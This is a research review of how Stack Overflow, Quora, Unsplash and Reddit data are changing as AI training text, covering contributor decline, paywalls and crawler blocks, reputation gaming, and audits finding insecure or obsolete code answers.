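The former askers may have been using chatbots to write their answers. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answer about 55,000 Stack Overflow questions and measured how similar people's answers were in meaning to the model's. The former askers' answers became significantly more similar after ChatGPT's release. This fits with people pasting or adapting chatbot replies, although they could also have picked up the style from reading them. If they were pasting, some of the newest text developers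 get from Stack Overflow is model output presented as human advice.

Whether the remaining posts are better or worse depends on the measure. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the votes that posts received in their first five weeks and found no significant change after ChatGPT arrived. They concluded that chatbots were displacing good posts as well as weak ones. But votes also depend on who is reading, so the average could stay the same even if the posts changed, provided the voters changed too.

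In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly to see how questions about Python had changed. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8% three years after ChatGPT's release, while basic ones fell from an average of 33.5% to about 6.7%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly in popular subjects, where models have the most old answers to learn from. Advanced questions gained share in both popular and obscure subjects.

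Quinn and Gutt (2023) also found that engagement fell and questions became more complex, according to *Beyond Code*. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites research by Helic and colleagues that found the remaining questions are harder, longer and more informative.

Hard questions make up a larger share of the total than before, but their number has probably fallen. If advanced questions had made up 15% of the whole site around the time of ChatGPT's release, people would have been asking about 11,000 a month. In July 2026, the site received only 1,304 questions of all kinds. Developers are getting far fewer new problems, though a typical one is probably more useful to them than before.

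Han and colleagues graded questions, and hard questions can attract wrong answers. They may even attract more than easy ones do, since fewer readers know enough to object. The study had no comparison site. It relied on the timing of the change and on a check that found no similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022, so it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's first release from those of later models or changes in programming itself. Han and colleagues also treat posts written after Stack Overflow's ban as mostly human. They admit that the ban was imperfectly enforced, and evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests this was true for answers too.

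### Contributors whose work becomes training data

People might also stop contributing because they object to AI companies using their work. ChatGPT's release can't isolate that motive, because it also gave everyone an alternative to the forum. The clearest test comes from *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024), which studied Unsplash, a site where people share photos for others to use for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that companies could use to train AI.

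Unsplash's staff used a database query rather than picking the photographers by hand. The query selected photos that an editor had featured and that software had tagged as nature, then stopped at 25,000 without sorting them by popularity or age. Inclusion was therefore partly luck, so comparing contributors inside and outside the dataset is more persuasive than comparing people who chose different options.

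Contributors whose photos were in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Photographers with professional equipment and those with more successful pictures reacted most strongly. People with several photos in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The contributors' Instagram activity didn't show the same drop, so they seem to have been withdrawing from Unsplash rather than from photography.

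The photos people continued to upload were also less useful as new training data. Across the site, uploads became about 5% less varied and about 30% less novel, judging by how closely their keywords matched those of existing photos. Peukert and colleagues attributed this mainly to which contributors had stopped uploading. These figures measure difference from existing photos and don't show whether a photo is good or an answer is true.

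The comparison is imperfect because Unsplash released a second dataset at the same time, covering its whole collection, for non-commercial research. The work of contributors outside the commercial dataset could therefore also be used for AI training, so the study measures the additional effect of easier, commercial use.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to written answers. A photographer may lose a sale when a model can produce a similar picture, but people who answer on Stack Overflow don't sell their answers. The Zhihu hosts are more like the photographers because they wrote free answers so that readers would remember their names and pay for a talk. A chatbot that repeats their advice without their names removes that benefit. Contributors in that position might react as the photographers did, but the Unsplash study can't show whether they would.

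## What paywalls and crawler blocks keep out of training text

Zhihu's hosts gave away written answers and charged for talks, so a developer who copied the site's public pages got only the written answers. Other sites charge for written answers or ask AI companies to keep away their crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages. A model learns only from the answers its developer can reach, and those may differ from the rest.

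A short calculation shows when the difference matters. Let *w* be the share of answers that a site withholds, *H* the share of withheld answers that are correct, and *R* the share of reachable answers that are correct. The accuracy of all the answers together, minus the accuracy of the reachable ones, is

w × (H − R).

Suppose a site puts 5% of its answers behind a paywall, and 90% of those are correct, compared with 70% of the free ones. The free answers are 1 percentage point less accurate than all the answers together. In a specialised subject where 40% of the answers are behind the paywall, the same accuracy rates produce a difference of 8 points. If only half of the paid answers are correct, the free answers are more accurate than all the answers together.

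### Paying people to ask

In 2018, before it charged anyone to read answers, Quora began paying people to write questions through its invitation-only Partner Program. Partners earned money based on the traffic their questions brought in, and they wrote tens of millions of them, according to TechCrunch's *Quora is shutting down the English version of its Partner Program* (2022). Quora closed the English version on September 1, 2022, but kept the programme going in at least 16 other languages, where it thought its newer and smaller sites still needed help to grow.

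A partner in Quora's programme earned the same from a popular question whether its answers were right or wrong, and earned little from a difficult question that few people looked up. The company's head of communications told users that the programme had produced more good answers to questions that people were searching for but nobody had yet asked on the site. In an interview quoted in *Why Quora Isn’t Useful Anymore*, Williams, a prominent contributor who joined the programme, remembered it as an effort to think up questions that would draw more views. Both accounts could be accurate. A question that many people search for can attract an excellent answer, but a count of questions doesn't show how often that happened.

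In the same piece, an anonymous former Quoran recalls that the site began shortening questions, officially to make them more visible on Google. The short questions left out details that specialists needed, such as the specifics of a business problem. If that account is right, Quora's public pages were already losing unusual, expert material before the paywall.

### What Quora+ pays for

Quora (2021) announced in August that contributors could start charging readers. Those who ran Spaces, pages devoted to a single topic, could set their own subscription price, and Quora kept 5% of it. Others could put their work into Quora+, a bundle that cost readers $5 a month or $50 a year. Quora split each subscriber's payment among contributors based on how much of their work the subscriber read, and gave a larger share to those the subscriber followed (Indie Hackers, *Quora launches monetization features*).

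Quora+ was still on sale in August 2025, at $6.99 a month or $47.88 a year, according to *Quora* (Balasinorwala and Schultz, 2025), a company profile written for an investment firm. Quora had ended Space subscriptions and advertising revenue sharing in November 2024, which left Quora+ as the way for writers to earn from their answers.

Paying writers by reading time rewards length and entertainment. Suppose a subscriber's $5 covers 50 minutes of reading in a month, and Quora divides it by time alone. A writer who answers a tax question precisely in a one-minute paragraph gets 10 cents, while one who works the same advice into a ten-minute story gets $1. Readers may stop following a writer whose advice turns out badly, but only if they find out that it did.

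Balasinorwala and Schultz explain that an algorithm decides case by case whether a non-subscriber may read a paid answer on Quora, which Quora calls adaptive paywalling. A crawler without a subscription might therefore collect some paid answers and miss others, and it is difficult to say exactly which. Quora also limits how many pages people can read without an account. Unless Quora exempts crawlers, that limit could withhold far more text than the paywall, because it applies to free answers too.

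Quora's paywall probably covers a small part of the site. Quora kept its existing content free when Quora+ began, according to the polling company YouGov, and Quora had not disclosed its number of subscribers by August 2025. Developers have certainly obtained some Quora answers, since *WorldPM* used votes from the site to label preference pairs.

### Does the free text consist of advertising?

Evidence from Zhihu suggests that a paywall does not leave only promotional text in the open. Hosts of paid talks had a strong incentive to sell their best answers and use free ones as advertisements, but the paid feature did not measurably lower crowd workers' ratings of the free answers, and most of the hosts' articles did not promote a talk. Quora also has 11 years of public answers from before it offered subscriptions, when writers could not have been holding anything back for paying readers.

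Paywalls may raise the share of promotional answers among those that remain free. Quora sells businesses Promoted Answers, long replies that resemble ordinary ones, and marketers also post ordinary answers. Indie Hackers, a site for people starting small companies, assured its readers that a helpful Quora post linked to their product would almost certainly improve their search ranking. Sellers want as many people as possible to see their answers, so they have no reason to put them behind a paywall. Suppose a site has 1,000 free answers, of which 100 are promotional. If contributors move 200 of the others behind a paywall, the promotional share of the free answers rises from 10% to 12.5%.

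The loss of paid answers would do little harm if they were written mainly to hold readers' attention. Quora's payment formula makes that possible, but a long answer can also be thorough, and an expert may agree to explain something properly only for money. Reading time and upvotes wouldn't be enough to tell which is true, so people who know the subject would have to grade paid and free answers to similar questions.

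*More Can Be Less* examines the business of charging fees to view single answers, which raises the same uncertainty about what is kept out of training text. A crawler that missed Fenda's recordings would have missed both doctors' advice and the replies that askers had bought only to resell.

### How much text crawler rules cover

A site can let AI crawlers read its marketing and bar them from the rest without using a paywall. Its owner can post a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each may visit. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reproduces the rules that the video site Vimeo set for OpenAI's crawler. They bar it from everything except the company blog and pages about features, business plans and similar topics, which a comment in the file describes as marketing or informational pages.

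Healthline, a health information site, makes no such exceptions in the rules that Calvano quotes. It bars the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, ByteDance and Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training. Site owners write a separate rule for each crawler, so they can choose which companies to block.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, measured such restrictions in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) by checking 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in the training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources, according to the abstract quoted in FlowingData's *Decline in data for AI bots to scrape* (2024). Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

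Full crawler blocks cover 5% of C4 but 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sites, so the loss is far from random. Terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, including around 40% from sites that have not fully blocked crawlers. A developer that obeys only robots.txt would still collect most of that 40%, while one that also obeyed the terms of service could lose several times as much text as the first.

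These percentages measure what sites permit and do not show how much text is missing from any model. C4 already contains the restricted pages, so anyone with a copy of it has them. The restrictions matter when a developer wants a newer copy of the pages or decides to apply the new rules to old text. The percentages also cover the whole web, including news sites and shops, so they don't measure the share of forum answers that developers have lost.

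Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary. A user of Meta Stack Exchange, where contributors discuss how the Stack Exchange network is run, made this point in a debate about the company's efforts against scraping. Reputable crawlers follow the file, but scrapers that already ignore the licence on people's posts would presumably ignore it too. A developer who follows such rules could therefore end up with less text than one who ignores them. Developers who comply can still get Stack Overflow posts another way, because the company publishes them in bulk.

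### Reddit's licences and lawsuits

A developer can also pay for access. Axios reported that Reddit, which holds more than 22 billion posts and comments, has signed licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. Those two companies can use text that an unlicensed competitor is not supposed to collect, so the gaps in a model's training text depend partly on which contracts its developer has signed.

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its text without permission. Its case against Anthropic, filed in June 2025, was still in progress in October, according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Perplexity for Data Scraping*. On October 22, Reddit also sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It accuses them of getting around technical barriers, in part by collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results, according to Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA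 Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss*.

Perplexity described the suit as a show of strength by Reddit in its data negotiations with Google and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers* reported that the company also said it had never trained AI models on content. If that is true, the case concerns AI search more than training, and a victory for Reddit would mainly change which posts Perplexity can fetch when somebody asks a question.

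In the summer of 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to dismiss Reddit's central claims against Perplexity AI and SerpApi, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. Engelmayer did dismiss Reddit's state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, Mealey's' *Judge* (2026) reported. The ruling did not decide whether the companies did what Reddit alleges. Search Engine World notes that Reddit's users generally keep the copyright in their own posts, which complicates its case, and that Google had recently suffered a setback with a similar argument against SerpApi.

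Reddit's accusation about search results also points to a weakness in any crawler block. A site can block crawlers from its own pages, but not from the extracts that search engines show or the passages that people quote elsewhere. Popular answers are more likely to be copied in these ways, so a block may remove rare advice more thoroughly than common advice. None of the lawsuits or audits measures this effect.

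### Older answers and different authors

Restrictions can leave developers with older text as well as less of it. If a site bars crawlers in 2024, developers may still hold copies from 2019, but they can't add what people have written since without breaking the law or ignoring the site's rules. Quora+ has a similar effect because existing answers stayed free at the start. Its paywall mostly withholds answers written after August 2021, so the free collection is older on average than the full one.

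*Consent in Crisis* predicts that the new rules will make general web text used for training less fresh and less diverse if developers respect them. This would be hard to test on answer platforms. Stack Overflow's text would be growing older even without restrictions, because people now post so little there. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare the dates of pages that developers collected from similar sites with and without new rules, but developers rarely publish lists of what they collected.

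A change in who wrote the remaining text is even harder to detect. The 28% figure shows a shift between websites, but a doctor and a salesperson can write on the same website. A crawler copies text from both without recording their qualifications. The closest evidence comes from Unsplash, where photographers with professional equipment cut their uploads most after the site released photos for AI training. If experts on answer platforms reacted similarly, the average quality of the text might drop noticeably even if the amount barely fell.

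Contributors who object to AI training can also delete their existing posts, but the site's policy on copies affects how much that achieves. Anyone who has downloaded Stack Overflow's posts in bulk still has the answers that were deleted later. Quora, by contrast, has long barred the Internet Archive from saving its pages. Willison (2024) quotes an explanation that Quora wanted people to be able to remove or anonymise sensitive answers years later, for instance after changing jobs. The company once offered to lift the block if the archive would drop answers that their writers had removed, according to a passage from its robots.txt file in *Quora Keeps the World's Knowledge For Itself*. Deleting an answer on Quora therefore leaves fewer public copies, but it doesn't remove the answer from a training collection that a developer has already built.

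AI search would lose a deleted answer sooner, the next time it fetched the page. Whether its replies got worse would depend on who had deleted their answer in protest. If Dana deleted the flawed file-handling code, the system would find only the safer answer. If the author of the safer answer deleted it, the page would lose just a few lines of text, but the system would be left with Dana's code.

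## Studies of reputation gaming on Stack Overflow

Some Stack Overflow users have voted for answers to help their friends. Language model developers who keep only high-scoring answers, or who turn scores into preference pairs, treat those votes as judgments of the answers. Stack Overflow doesn't reveal who voted for what, so outside researchers have relied on users' complaints and the public notices that appear when someone loses points.

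### What users complain about

For *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2024), the journal version of their 2021 preprint, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues first searched two "meta" sites, where people discuss Stack Overflow and its parent network, for "voting ring". The March 2018 search returned 8,551 posts, from which they drew a random sample of 1,697. They sorted the sample into posts that described a kind of fraud, posts that only raised related concerns, and irrelevant posts. Two researchers coded 97 posts together and another 58 separately. They agreed on 83.3% of the 58 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, which corrects for chance agreement), and one of them then coded the rest.

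Only 74 of the 1,697 posts described a kind of fraud. The journal version lists four kinds, where the preprint had listed six. The preprint's list included two ways to hurt someone else, by downvoting their posts in revenge or ganging up to close their questions. The other four raise a user's own score:

- **Voting rings.** Friends answer one another's questions and upvote the results. One complaint described students at a single university who had created dozens of accounts, posted poor questions and answered them with mostly plagiarised text.
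- **Bounty gaming.** The asker gives the bounty to a friend instead of the best answerer. One user answered a question with a 50-point bounty and heard nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a new account posted a near copy, which the asker accepted within minutes.
- **Badge hunting.** The "Reversal" badge goes to someone whose answer scores at least 20 on a question that scores −5 or lower. A group can downvote the question and upvote the answer to produce both numbers.
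- **Edit gaming.** An accepted edit to someone else's post earns 2 points, so some users make trivial edits.

Voting rings came up most often, but the researchers had searched for those words, which favours posts about rings over posts about bounties or edits. Complaints are also a poor guide to how common any kind of gaming is, because an unnoticed ring produces none, a clumsy one may produce dozens, and some people complain about rings they only suspect. The 74 posts make up about 4% of the sample, which is a share of posts in a search for voting rings, not of users or votes.

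### Closed groups and sudden jumps

People in a voting ring can hide their votes, but their answers are public. Using data from September 2018, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues picked out every pair of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions. This left 21,072 users and 50,331 answers. The team treated each answer as a link and divided the users into communities with the Louvain method, which looks for the division with the highest modularity:

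Q = (1/2m) × Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m]

The sum covers pairs of users in the same community. Aᵢⱼ is the number of answers that users *i* and *j* have exchanged, kᵢ is the number of exchanges involving user *i*, and *m* is the total number of exchanges in the network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the number of exchanges expected between *i* and *j* by chance. Suppose two users have exchanged 10 answers with each other and none with anyone else, in a network of 50,000 answers. The expected number is 10 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.001, far below the actual 10, so the method puts the pair in one community.

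The team then flagged communities that had no such two-way exchanges with outsiders and also met the conditions of a further test. The most accurate test required at least eight answers, all posted within 24 hours of the question, and it flagged 37 communities containing 111 people. Another required at least ten answers, all accepted. Others checked for near-identical questions or answers.

A second method looked for sudden jumps in reputation between data releases three months apart. It gave each user a score of

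(points gained − average gain) / average gain.

Active users gained about 15 points on average, so someone who gained 450 would score 29. The lowest threshold, 28, flagged 20,566 people. An honest person could easily exceed it, because 45 upvotes on answers are worth 450 points. The highest threshold, 130, required a gain of nearly 2,000 points and flagged 1,858 people.

To check the results, the team searched flagged users' public reputation histories for notices that Stack Overflow had removed points. They checked everyone when a method flagged few people and a sample when it flagged many. On average, 58% of users flagged by the group method and 78% of those flagged by the jump method had at least one notice. The study's headline figure of "around 60–80%" refers to these shares. Among the users the team checked, none were flagged by both methods.

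### What a lost vote proves

Stack Overflow uses two notices for lost votes, and both can have innocent causes. "Voting corrected" means that one person voted on many of another's posts within a short time. The voter could be a friend, or a reader who liked one answer and upvoted all of the author's other posts. On Meta Stack Exchange, a staff member discussed an unusual case in which the fraud check seemed to have caught legitimate votes because one account had posted many answers to the same question for a staff-run evaluation.

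The other notice, "User was removed", is weaker evidence. It appears when someone who voted for the user's posts no longer has an account, even if that person chose to leave. Popular authors should expect a few such notices because so many strangers vote for their posts. Suppose one vote in 1,000 comes from an account that later disappears. A user with 100 upvotes then has about a 10% chance of getting at least one notice, and a user with 1,900 upvotes has an 85% chance. Users flagged by the jump method and seemingly confirmed by a notice had an average of 19,190 points, roughly what 1,900 upvotes on answers would earn.

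The amounts removed also suggest that many of these high scorers were innocent. They had lost an average of 147 points, less than 1% of their reputation, over about seven notices, or around two upvotes per notice. The people confirmed in closed groups had lost 260 points from a much lower average reputation of 5,501, or nearly 5%, which looks more like coordinated voting. Colleagues or classmates might exchange eight quick answers honestly, but the group method still provides stronger evidence of gaming.

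Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared their methods with a simpler one that flagged anyone with an above-average gain. Only 7% of those users had lost votes. But that check covered only September to December 2018, while the team downloaded the entire histories of the users their own methods had flagged. If they counted lost votes from all those years, the comparison is biased towards their methods.

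Some cheats are missing from the results because Stack Overflow can delete the worst offenders' accounts and posts. If the method finds a ring that the company never caught, that ring counts as a false positive. The 60–80% result therefore doesn't estimate the share of users who cheat or the share of cheats whom Stack Overflow catches.

### Stack Overflow's defences

Stack Overflow started cancelling suspicious votes automatically in December 2008. A few months later, the company's *More Voting Anomalies* (2009) announced that its daily check could also find sockpuppets, extra accounts that one person uses to vote for their own posts. The company would delete those accounts and cancel their votes. It kept the details of the check secret so that users couldn't evade it, and promised at the time not to ban anyone.

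Moderators later became stricter. In a 2016 exchange quoted by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, a moderator tells a user that he deleted their account for joining a ring that had propped up "low-quality or incorrect content". Members who had contributed more got a strong warning, and staff cancelled their votes. This is rare direct testimony that a ring promoted wrong answers, though the moderator didn't say how many.

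The penalties can be large. One user with 4,551 points had lost 1,820 in a single day because of corrected votes. Stack Overflow also caps gains at 200 points a day, excluding bounties (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *Identifying Reputation Collectors in Community Question Answering (CQA) Sites*). The cap slows a voting ring but doesn't stop it from raising the score of a particular answer.

The 37 closed groups give some idea of how quickly the defences work. In 30 of them, at least one member had lost points. In about 24 of those 30, a loss came while the members were still answering one another, and in about 26 it came no later than 30 days after their last answer. Every member had lost points in only 54% of the 37 groups. Members who lost none may have escaped detection, or Stack Overflow may have cleared them using its private voting records. Some users kept going despite repeated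 losses, including one who lost points 78 times.

When Stack Overflow acts against reputation gaming, it often acts quickly, but outsiders can't tell how much it misses. The company could find out by letting researchers run a few harmless test voting rings and counting how many its check caught. The date of the data also matters to developers of language models, because a copy of the site made before a correction still contains the false votes.

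### What an honest score measures

Even when users don't cheat, a high reputation may reflect something other than expertise. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users’ expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues traced how 93,053 users had earned their points. All had at least 1,000 points and had been on the site for more than a year when Stack Overflow released the data in March 2017. Upvotes on answers supplied more than half the points for 78.5% of them, and upvotes on questions did so for another 13.8%.

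A good question can take skill to write, but it can also become popular because thousands of people share a problem that the asker couldn't solve. The 13.8% figure would probably be higher today because an upvote on a question, worth 5 points in the study, is now worth 10. Someone with 100 upvotes on questions and 60 on answers had 500 points from asking and 600 from answering under the old rule, but now has 1,000 from asking and the same 600 from answering.

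In the same breakdown, only 0.2% of these users had earned most of their points from edits, which Stack Overflow caps at 1,000 points in total, and 0.1% had earned most of theirs from bounties. Few established users can therefore have built their scores mainly by gaming edits or bounties.

For a typical user in the study, the most successful answer had supplied 12% of their reputation, and the top five had supplied 29%. The 12% is a median share of points, although the abstract's phrase "12% of users' entire reputation" could be read as the share of users who owed all their reputation to one answer. The median user had posted 60 answers, and about 35% of a typical user's answers had earned nothing. In an extreme case, one accepted answer with nearly 28,000 upvotes accounted for 75% of its author's points.

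If a developer gave extra weight to answers from users with high reputation scores, a person's most popular answer would increase the weight given to their weakest ones. Wang, German and colleagues propose the v-index to reduce this problem. A user has a v-index of *v* if *v* of their answers have at least *v* upvotes each. Suppose one person has an answer with 91 upvotes and nine answers with 1 each, while another has ten answers with 10 each. Both have earned 1,000 points from 100 upvotes, but the first has a v-index of 1 and the second has a v-index of 10.

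The v-index rewards consistency, but it still depends on votes. Because the study didn't test what users knew, it shows what goes into a reputation score but not how well the score predicts expertise. The share of points from answers rose with total reputation until about 40,000 points, then levelled off, which suggests that very high scores are better evidence of answering than moderately high ones.

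A ranking by reputation can also overlook active contributors. *Community security champions* (2024) found 424 people on Security Stack Exchange, a sister site, who were not on its official list of top answerers but had similar activity and interests. This similarity doesn't prove that they know as much as the top answerers.

### Reputation collectors

Some users build their reputation from many weak answers rather than one popular answer. Roy and colleagues called these users reputation collectors and looked for them on nine Stack Exchange sites, but not on Stack Overflow. They labelled an answer low-quality if its score was zero or negative. On Programmers, a site about software development, 23,791 of 142,191 answers met this definition.

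Of the people who wrote those answers, 336 had at least one accepted by the asker. Roy and colleagues then kept users who had at least five accepted answers and mostly helped people with below-average reputations. This left 161 reputation collectors, who made up 0.09% of users but had written 14.8% of the low-quality answers and 17.8% of the answers to questions that moderators closed as duplicates. On average across the nine sites, collectors made up 1.05% of users and wrote 18.88% of low-quality answers.

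Those percentages are weaker evidence against the collectors than they seem, because most people with an account write few answers or none, so a small group will write a large share of almost any kind of answer. The percentages should be compared with the collectors' share of all answers. If the 161 people on Programmers wrote 15% of all answers on the site, their answers were about as good as everyone else's by this measure. The method also selected people partly because they had written low-scoring answers, so it was bound to find that they wrote some.

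The label "collector" is doubtful because the data show what people answered but not why. An answer to an obscure question may have a score of zero because hardly anyone read it, and if the asker accepted it, it satisfied the one person known to have had the problem. Somebody who patiently helps beginners would also look much like a collector, because beginners have low reputations and often ask questions that others have asked before.

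Roy and colleagues identified a contrasting group of experts, called caretakers, by their accepted answers with at least three votes. On Programmers, caretakers averaged 380 reputation points and collectors averaged 494, so ranking the groups by reputation would put them in the wrong order if the labels are right. However, the caretakers' average is puzzlingly low, since it equals only 38 upvotes for people who had written about 48 answers each.

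### Chatbot answers posted for points

ChatGPT made it much easier to answer questions in bulk. A careful answer might take an hour and earn 30 points. In the same hour, someone who pastes a chatbot's reply every two minutes could post 30 answers. At an average of 2 points each, those answers would earn 60 points, twice the reward for the careful one. To remove the advantage, moderators would have to delete at least half of the pasted answers and the points they earned.

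Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on December 5, 2022, five days after its release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), users had posted thousands of answers that looked plausible but were often wrong, and an expert often had to read them carefully to spot the errors. The volunteers who normally check posts couldn't keep up. The moderators on duty that weekend called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. The company later let each site in its network decide, and Stack Overflow kept the ban.

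It is unclear how many people wanted points. Stack Overflow attributes many of the posts to people who were trying out the new tools and couldn't or wouldn't check the results. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on the Python language's forum, one participant warned that people and bots could use chatbot answers to build reputation and then post spam. That motive is plausible, but the participant didn't say how many cases there were.

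In June 2023, many of the network's volunteer moderators went on strike after the company restricted when they could act against suspected AI answers. The company argued that moderators were suspending innocent people, while the moderators feared a flood of bad answers. The strike ended that August after negotiations.

Both worries were reasonable, because even a fairly accurate detector can lead to many false accusations. Suppose chatbots wrote 500 of 10,000 answers, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 5% of the human answers. It would flag 400 chatbot answers and 475 human ones, so more than half of the accusations would be false. Ignoring the detector would leave all 500 chatbot answers on the site.

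Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated content was still in force in July 2026. It covers questions as well as answers, and forbids users to reword their own writing with a chatbot. Only the text on a user's profile is exempt. Moderators can act against a user even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable. Stack Overflow's *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* warns that the site will probably delete AI-generated posts along with any reputation they earned, and may suspend repeat offenders. Removing the reputation directly addresses the incentive to post such text, but only when moderators recognise it as AI-generated.

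*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, before and after the ban. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex relative to those on Reddit, and received more upvotes. Stack Overflow also had fewer new questions, answers and first-time contributors.

The ban came so soon after ChatGPT's release that their effects are hard to separate. The comparison with Reddit removes ChatGPT's influence only if ChatGPT affected both sites equally, and the findings of Burtch and colleagues suggest it did not. The decline in posts may therefore be due more to ChatGPT than to the ban. The evidence for a change in how people wrote is stronger, because it includes a check against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 participants. Participants put more effort into showing what they knew when AI text was not allowed. That effort could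 have led to longer answers with more upvotes even if the answers were no more accurate.

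## Audits that compare votes with correctness

An answer can score highly because of cheating, early posting or a popular question, so researchers need a standard other than votes to check whether it is correct. For code, they have used software documentation and lists of known security flaws. Most of these audits cover programming because few other subjects have such clear standards.

### Misused programming interfaces

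An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that lets one program use another. Many commands need to be used with others. Code that opens a file, for example, should also close it and handle errors. In *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) searched 380,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for the usual ways of calling each of 100 popular Java APIs. They kept 180 patterns that online documentation confirmed, then automatically checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts that used these APIs against the patterns.

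The check found possible misuse in 31% of the posts. The share was 29% among posts that an asker had accepted or other programmers had endorsed, and 34% among the rest. Approval was therefore a weak sign of correct code, and a developer who kept only the approved posts would barely reduce the error rate.

Two of the researchers read 400 of the flagged posts and judged that 289 could harm a program that reused the code unchanged. If that proportion holds for the other flagged posts, about 22% of all the posts contain a harmful misuse. Some contributors may leave out error handling to keep an example short and expect readers to add it, but a model trains on the example as posted. The study covers only one programming language, and its check can't detect answers that use every API properly but solve the wrong problem.

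### Insecure code that works

Insecure code can do exactly what the asker wanted, as Dana's file-handling code did. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues had reviewers label 1,360 code snippets from answers about Android, the phone operating system. The reviewers classed 420 of them, or 31%, as insecure, for reasons such as weak encryption or code that accepts any website claiming to be the right one. That share is probably too low for security code, because the study appears to have counted 342 snippets that had nothing to do with security as secure. Without them, the share would be about 41%.

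The team also searched 1.3 million Android apps and found at least one insecure snippet in 196,403 of them. Security-related code matched a question in 198,347 apps and an answer in 40,786. Training a model on whole pages therefore includes the askers' code, which may never have been offered as a solution.

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) labelled 1,429 answers containing Java security code and found that 644 (45%) were insecure. Answers about SSL/TLS, which protects web connections, were insecure most often, at 70%. The study covered only code that appeared on the site at least twice in nearly the same form. People view such answers more than others, so 45% isn't an error rate for all security answers. It may still be useful to developers of language models, since repeated text has more influence in training.

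| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Share accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% |
| Author's average reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Average views of the page | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average number of similar snippets in a group | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Insecure answers had almost three times the average score of secure ones, but a few very popular answers may account for this. A rank-based test, which extreme scores can't distort, found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes. The evidence shows that neither a high score nor an acceptance mark helped readers avoid insecure code, but it doesn't show that voters preferred it.

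Reputation may have been more useful than the 2019 study concludes. The site's most trusted members, those with at least 20,000 points, wrote 208 of the answers. Of these, 71 (34%) were still insecure, but the rate for everyone else was 47%, by subtraction. The gap is less certain because some users posted the same code several times.

Fischer and colleagues also found 109 users who had reused code in answers to different questions. In a sample of matching pairs, 45% did not directly answer the questions, and the researchers concluded that some users were pasting code to earn points, which is a reasonable guess about motive. The user who reused insecure code most often had posted nine such snippets and had 17,700 points, but seemed unaware of the flaws.

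The results of any such audit also depend on when it was done. Some of the oldest insecure answers used methods that experts discredited only later. The 2019 checklist accepted version 1.1 of TLS, which internet standards have since retired, so some answers that passed then would fail a new audit.

### Answers that go out of date

In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They found 52,177, and a manual check of 669 suggested that about 75% were obsolete. The obsolete answers found this way made up about 0.2% of the 23 million then on the site, but that is a poor estimate of the true rate because most outdated answers may never attract such a comment.

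The same study also ran a check that did not depend on comments, by searching for answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. Of 21,591 such answers, 10,793 referred to a document that a newer one had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of those. Advice based on a replaced standard can still work, so this isn't an error rate either, but it shows that people seldom update old answers.

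Readers flagged 58.4% of the obsolete answers within 24 hours of posting, so those answers were probably outdated from the start. People following a question also pay close attention to new answers, which makes early comments more likely. An answer that becomes outdated later may go unnoticed for years, and its author gains little by checking it. One Stack Overflow user said they didn't want to keep reworking answers in a field they might have left.

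Askers had accepted 44.1% of the obsolete answers. Without the acceptance rate for similar answers that were still current, that figure can't show whether accepted answers were more or less likely to be obsolete. Zhang and colleagues found no case in which an asker moved the acceptance mark after someone had pointed out that the answer was obsolete.

Of the obsolete answers, 63.8% could still help people using older software. Deleting them would harm those readers, but a model that learned the advice without the version number could give it to someone using newer software.

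### Why honest votes miss errors

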